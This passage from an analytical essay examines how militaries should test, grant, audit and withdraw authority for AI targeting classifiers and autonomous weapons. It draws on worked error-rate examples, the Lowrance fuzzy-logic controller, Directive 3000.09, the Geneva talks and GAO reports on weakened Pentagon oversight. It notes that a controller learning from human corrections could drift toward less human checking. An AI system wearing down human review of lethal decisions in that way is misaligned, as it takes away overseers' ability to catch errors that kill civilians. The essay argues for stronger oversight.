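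The duty to verify also depends on what other checks the attacker could make. If a truck is parked and a second drone could look at it in two minutes, the commander should send the drone, however good the machine's record is. If an incoming missile will arrive in 20 seconds, the machine's own check may be the only feasible one. Relying on a system with the same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one attack and negligent in another.

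### Whether a better machine could become compulsory

Heller thinks the law could eventually require states to use autonomous weapons. The protocol requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, so he argues that a state would have to use such a weapon instead of soldiers if doing so could reduce civilian casualties. Arkin suggests a similar moral duty and compares it with Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided munitions in cities.

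*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states are obliged to deploy an autonomous weapon even if it only matches the average performance of human-controlled systems, such as drones, in obeying the laws of war. The reasons it gives are that the attacker's own people would suffer less psychological harm and bear less guilt.

Those benefits are real but do not help civilians on the other side. Under Simpson and Müller's conditions, a machine that only matched the human risk would not be good enough. The average crew is also a weak standard if some crews do much better than others, since the military could learn from its best crews instead.

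A military is not automatically obliged to use a machine, even one that clearly beats its analysts. An attacker has to consider every feasible way to reduce civilian harm, including waiting, choosing another weapon or having a person check the machine's output. It would have a duty to use the machine alone only if that were safer for civilians than all of these options. A duty to use a system the military already owns is also different from a duty to buy one. But a military that owned the better system and left it in storage because its officers disliked it would struggle to justify the extra deaths.

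### People using the machine

The choice between a person and a machine is partly artificial, because people choose where to use an autonomous weapon, prepare it and decide when to stop. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon's reliability cannot be separated from its user and surroundings. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, but it will jam less often if a trained marine regularly clears out the sand. The right comparison is therefore between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones.

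Wood gives the example of an anti-radiation missile, which generally heads for the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed. The attack would be negligent even if the missile had proved perfectly reliable in tests.

The machine's own error rate is still useful. If a classifier fails in dust, even an expert user can only keep it out of dusty places, and only if they know about the fault. But a military with well-trained crews could responsibly use a weapon that another military should not.

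People disagree about what role humans should have. Heller doubts that anyone can supervise such weapons effectively in combat, because operators may trust them too much or too little, lose concentration, or face a swarm too large to follow. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people decide beforehand, when they have time to think and are not under fire, which targets a weapon may attack and whether it can do so properly.

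Certification seems necessary, but it cannot replace supervision everywhere. Someone who approved the weapon in the morning does not know that a school bus has since stopped beside the target. If the machine cannot recognise the change and call off the attack, a person has to. Simpson and Müller's demand for the lowest feasible risk also supports supervision. In the vehicle test, requiring the analysts and the machine to agree cut the number of civilian vehicles in danger from ten to five. If the military has time for that check, it should not use the machine alone merely because the machine beats the analysts alone.

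French would also limit what the software shows a soldier. She sees a moral difference between reporting three men's location and activity and labelling them 59 percent likely to be hostile. A soldier given only the location and activity still has to judge whether the men are hostile, whereas one given the label may defer to it. She would welcome software that nudged troops towards assuming that someone is a civilian. Such software would miss more fighters, but its mistakes would be less likely to cause a wrongful killing.

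### Incoming missiles and people in a town

Two systems with the same 98 percent accuracy can warrant different decisions about whether to use them. Suppose one protects a warship and the other looks for fighters in a town, and each misclassifies 2 percent of real targets and 2 percent of everything else. These numbers are again invented, and the ship's system examines 1,000 objects over many attacks.

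| | Objects approaching a ship | People in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or people examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real targets | 950 missiles | 10 fighters |
| Protected | 50 aircraft | 990 civilians |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Real targets missed | 19 | 0 or 1 |
| Protected objects or people flagged | 1 | 20 |
| Flags that are right | 99.9% | 33% |
| Time for another check | Seconds | Often minutes or hours |
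| Likely result of holding fire | The missile hits the ship | The fighter remains free, and may attack later |

On the ship, the case for letting the system fire is strong. Nineteen missed missiles could kill many sailors, but a crew working by hand would probably miss far more. The system destroys an incoming object, so the objection about respect hardly applies unless that object is an aircraft. A second check may not be feasible, and doing nothing is also likely to kill people. The commander can be responsible for switching the system on only when the threat justifies it and for keeping friendly aircraft away.

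The case for using such a system depends on the conditions, and calling a weapon defensive is not enough to justify its use. If Patriot had wrongly engaged 2 percent of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war, it would have fired at about 820 friendly aircraft. A system with 98 percent accuracy would have been disastrous there, but it might be worth using on a ship under heavy attack in an empty sea.

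In the town, the system should not trigger attacks. Two-thirds of the people it flags are civilians, so the rule on doubt alone forbids attacking someone just because the system flagged them. A high enough threshold might make 98 percent of its flags correct. But the military would still have to ask whether a man with a rifle was taking part in the fighting, whether he was trying to surrender, and who was standing near him. It could often keep watching instead, so it would also have to explain any decision to attack sooner.

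Heller discusses such a case, in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs towards them. He expects a machine to be good at telling a toy from a real gun. But he accepts that a human soldier would understand the scene better if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that makes the game obvious.

People on different sides of the debate therefore agree more about these two cases than about autonomous weapons in general. Arkin wants to start with narrow situations. Sparrow thinks using such weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He thinks the usual objections are much weaker for limited roles against particular kinds of targets, but he still supports a ban because of his argument about respect. His definition of an autonomous weapon is meant to separate simpler automatic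 systems like the Phalanx from the more troubling kind.

The system in the town could still save lives if the military used it to stop its own attacks. Analysts with a 5 percent error rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 civilians. If the military attacked only people whom the machine also flagged, and the machine's errors overlapped with the analysts' as they did in the vehicle test, about 40 of those civilians would be cleared and about ten would remain flagged. Roughly half of the people flagged by both would still be civilians, so the military would need more evidence before attacking any of them.

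## Granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

A commander could reasonably let the ship's system fire on its own in an empty sea but forbid the town's system to trigger any attack, even though both are 98 percent accurate. Passing a test should therefore permit one version of the software to do one task, in the conditions tested and for a limited time. For the vehicle classifier, the written permission might cover daytime drone video in one district but exclude footage filmed through dust. It would also set the threshold and cap the number of vehicles the system examines each day.

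### Four stages of authority

A military can grant authority in steps, as hospitals do with trainee doctors. This is one possible sequence.

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed to advance | Findings that send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record answers that nobody acts on | Fewer false positives and misses than the analysts, as scored by independent referees; no failure in a disqualifying subgroup; acceptable results when a team tries to deceive it | A failed subgroup, or a serious error that nobody can explain (back to the developers) |
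| Advice | Show its answer to analysts, who decide | Analysts make fewer errors with the system than without it, and catch most planted errors | Analysts copy its mistakes, or attacks increase faster than staff can check them |
| Action with human approval | Prepare an attack that a person must approve | Approvers catch planted errors at combat pace; live trials show that the system stops on command | Approval becomes routine, or an attack hits a protected object because of the system's error |
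| Action within a bounded area and target type | Select and attack one kind of target inside set limits | Regular audits and repeated trials, to keep this authority | An attack outside the limits or on a protected object, or a change in what else is in the area |

The standard for giving advice can be fairly low, since a wrong flag then costs only a second look.

Moving from advice to approval changes the person's task, even though a person still decides. An analyst who receives advice starts with no attack planned, while an approver receives a planned attack and has to find a reason to stop it. In the district where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the machine flags 98 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. Suppose approvers catch 60 percent of the false positives and approve every attack on a military vehicle. They would then also approve attacks on about 79 civilian vehicles, and only 55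 percent of approved attacks would be on military ones. To raise that to 95 percent, they would have to catch more than 97 percent of the false positives. If they can't, their approval alone will not make the attacks acceptable, and the military should raise the threshold or add a better check.

The last stage removes the check on each attack, so the military needs to know as much about the area as about the classifier. In the 2003 Iraq war, a rule that withdrew automatic fire whenever friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered missiles would have applied before Patriot's first mistake.

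Many systems, such as the one in the town, should never reach the last stage, however long they have given good advice.

### Taking authority back

Reducing a system's authority should be easier than expanding it. An official outside the unit that wants the system should approve each expansion, but any operator should be able to suspend the system immediately.

A single serious error can be enough reason to suspend a weapon. Suppose evaluators believe that a weapon attacks a protected object once in 10,000 engagements, but it attacks one within the first 500. If they were right about the rate, the chance of an error that early would be about 5 percent. They may have been unlucky, but they should suspend the weapon until they know what happened.

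Returning to an earlier stage of authority can be dangerous if nobody has practised it. The standby order that followed Patriot's first friendly-fire shootdown in 2003 helped cause the second. A military should test each fallback arrangement before it needs one. It also needs enough analysts who can still do the work without the system.

### Audits, incident reports and expiry dates

After a handover, the military can reverse the silent run, so that the machine's decisions take effect while analysts judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing its answers. Referees score both sets of decisions, which keeps the human baseline up to date.

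Random audits can also reveal when the machine gets worse. Suppose that each month auditors establish the true identity of 200 randomly chosen vehicles. At an error rate of 2 percent, they should find about four errors. If they suspend the system whenever they find nine or more, they will do so needlessly about once in 50 months. If the error rate rises to 6 percent, they have an 85 percent chance of noticing within a month. They would take nearly seven months on average to notice a rise to 3 percent.

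Audits of this size are much worse at finding missed targets. If a new disguise made the machine miss 31 of the district's 100 military vehicles, a random sample of 200 unflagged vehicles would have only a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the 31. The army would probably learn more by disguising some of its own trucks and driving them past the drone.

Crews also need to report incidents, even when nobody was hurt. Waymo's injury figures did not show that its cars were passing school buses illegally. For a targeting system, reports should cover attacks cancelled at the last moment, flags that a reviewer overturned, and periods when the system gave no answer. The reports should go to an office outside the unit, because a unit that depends on the system has a reason to explain away its errors.

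After an update, the new version should start again in silent running while the old one keeps its authority. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves little time for this. It requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). To complete a silent run of 500 independent cases in that time, referees would have to establish the true identity of about 17 vehicles a day. The deadline applies to general-purpose models, which many offices use for much less dangerous work, but for targeting it would leave time for little more than replaying old cases.

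Permission to use the system should expire even if the software doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation suggests that a failure-free record supports confidence in about as much future use as it covered. If a system handled 30,000 test cases without a certain serious fault and now handles 10,000 a day, it will reach that number in three days. Every case that referees check in an audit adds to the record. The permission should also end on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, and earlier if the season, the sensor or the enemy's methods change.

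Authority should lapse unless someone renews it, so that the people who want to keep the system have to produce fresh evidence. But a lapse during a battle could leave a ship undefended, so a named senior officer could extend the authority for a few days and record the reason.

### Letting the system's confidence decide what people check

A staged scheme applies the same checks to every target until someone changes the stage. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College proposal by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, would vary the checks from one target to the next. It is meant for a war between large armies, in which software might find thousands of targets faster than analysts could re-inspect them. A target waiting for re-inspection can move away or attack.

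Their controller has two main inputs. One is the classifier's confidence in its identification. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial. A commander might turn it down in a crowded city, and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The controller then chooses one of three levels of human involvement:

- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every step before the target moves on.
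- **Moderate:** software carries out the steps, but a person inspects its output if the classifier's confidence or the assessment of risk to civilians and friendly forces fails to meet a strict threshold.
- **Minimum:** software finds and tracks the target, chooses a weapon and assesses the risk of unintended harm, with no human check in between.

At every level, a human officer makes the final decision to attack.

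The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so a tiny change in confidence doesn't abruptly change how much people check. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, one for each combination, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If the four rules called for moderate, minimum, maximum and moderate involvement, the average would be 0.5. Any average between 0.25 and 0.75 means moderate involvement.

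The design directs analysts' limited attention to the doubtful cases, which seems better than having tired analysts glance at everything. A confidence score cannot reveal a target the classifier never detected, so Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to spot-check raw images without any cues from the software, and developers to retrain the classifier on the mistakes the analysts find.

The main weakness is that the controller depends on well-calibrated confidence. It treats the classifier's softmax scores, which a neural network produces by scaling its raw outputs so that they add up to 1, as probabilities. In the Air Force trial with the wrong camera angle, a program that reported 90 percent confidence was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. Given scores like these, the controller would reduce the checks in conditions that called for more of them.

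Moderate involvement would give little protection against this, because an overconfident classifier can pass even a strict confidence threshold. The officer who authorises the attack might then be the first person to look closely at the target, using information the software had prepared. Lowrance and colleagues note that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as when one trained on exposed targets in summer is used on partly hidden ones in winter. But neither of the controller's two inputs would reveal the change of season.

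They do allow for more inputs. The military could measure how much the live image differs from the test images and require maximum human involvement when the difference is large, whatever the classifier's confidence. It could also send a random share of high-confidence targets through every human check to show how often the confidence was misplaced.

The commander's dial also needs a limit, because a commander gains from speed while civilians bear much of the risk of a mistake. A higher headquarters could restrict how far a commander can turn it in populated areas.

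Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested the controller in an experiment. They suggest that a later version could learn how much human involvement to require, with rewards and penalties based on whether a person had to correct its past decisions. That could go badly wrong if people had automation bias. They would make few corrections because they had stopped checking its decisions, and the controller would learn to require even less human involvement.

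### What weapons reviews require

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this phrase covers software that only gives advice. The state conducts the review itself, chooses its own method and does not have to publish the result.

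The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023, adds rules for autonomy. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after changes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exemptions include certain supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or very heavy attacks.

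A newer version may already have replaced the 2023 directive. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement could make it hard to tell which systems need the additional approvals.

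The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the scheme above, this would be a move from action with human approval to the final stage. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

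Britain has ratified the protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. Since 2022 its policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers reported on their work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

None of Article 36, the 2023 directive and the British requirement for human involvement sets a numerical accuracy threshold. A single threshold for all weapons would not suit both the ship and the town. But reviewers could require every approval to include limits for false positives and misses specific to that weapon, and the conditions in which those limits apply. Without such limits, an official can approve a weapon as sufficiently reliable and nobody can later show that it fell short.

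### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could make some of these requirements binding, but governments are still far from agreeing on one. A week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that countries did not commit to binding rules. The UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed this before the conference, but failed.

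About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But the United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons might leave out the countries with the most advanced systems.

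For now, each state decides how much evidence its own weapons need, so it matters a great deal whether anyone inside that state can check the evidence independently.

### Who can check the evidence

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the congressional auditor GAO, examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to safe and trustworthy AI. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when it moved under the official in charge of research and engineering.

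According to GAO, the January strategy aims to prioritise speed and puts the department on a wartime footing. It calls for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. Such measures would help a commander only if they included errors, because a count of targets processed per day would make a fast, careless system look successful.

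Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing the GAO study, reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. A council where officials were supposed to solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

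GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not follow the Responsible AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, a military that does not monitor a system in use has no good way of knowing when to withdraw that system's authority. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

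Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point about delay, since soldiers and civilians can die while a better system waits for approval. That can justify accepting less evidence before use, at least in an emergency, but not leaving a system unmonitored afterwards, because monitoring need not delay its introduction.

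The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, has also shrunk. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered cuts, to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to 4 and had regained only one by then. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors.

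These cuts affect the quality of checking as well as the amount. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-tracked programmes. GAO has since asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees these programmes at all.

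The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, manages the repository that holds the office's digital test data, and GAO asked whether the department needs one of its own. If the inputs and reference answers from a long test record disappeared when a contract ended, nobody could replay them on the next version of the software. The Pentagon plans to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of 2026, according to GAO.

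Some testing requirements may be waived before anyone applies them. Kane and Chaudhry report that the January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive some of its requirements. Kane and Chaudhry also report that Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for military AI, and that by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

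Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and think many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they object to the Pentagon's reliance on companies to assess their own products. They want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already evaluate classified systems. Testers there would compare each new version with human analysts on classified operational data. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but GAO's figures support much of their case about staffing.

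The XVIII Airborne Corps made such a comparison in 2024, and soldiers clearly beat Maven. Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public figures, although the Pentagon has since used Maven in a war with Iran.
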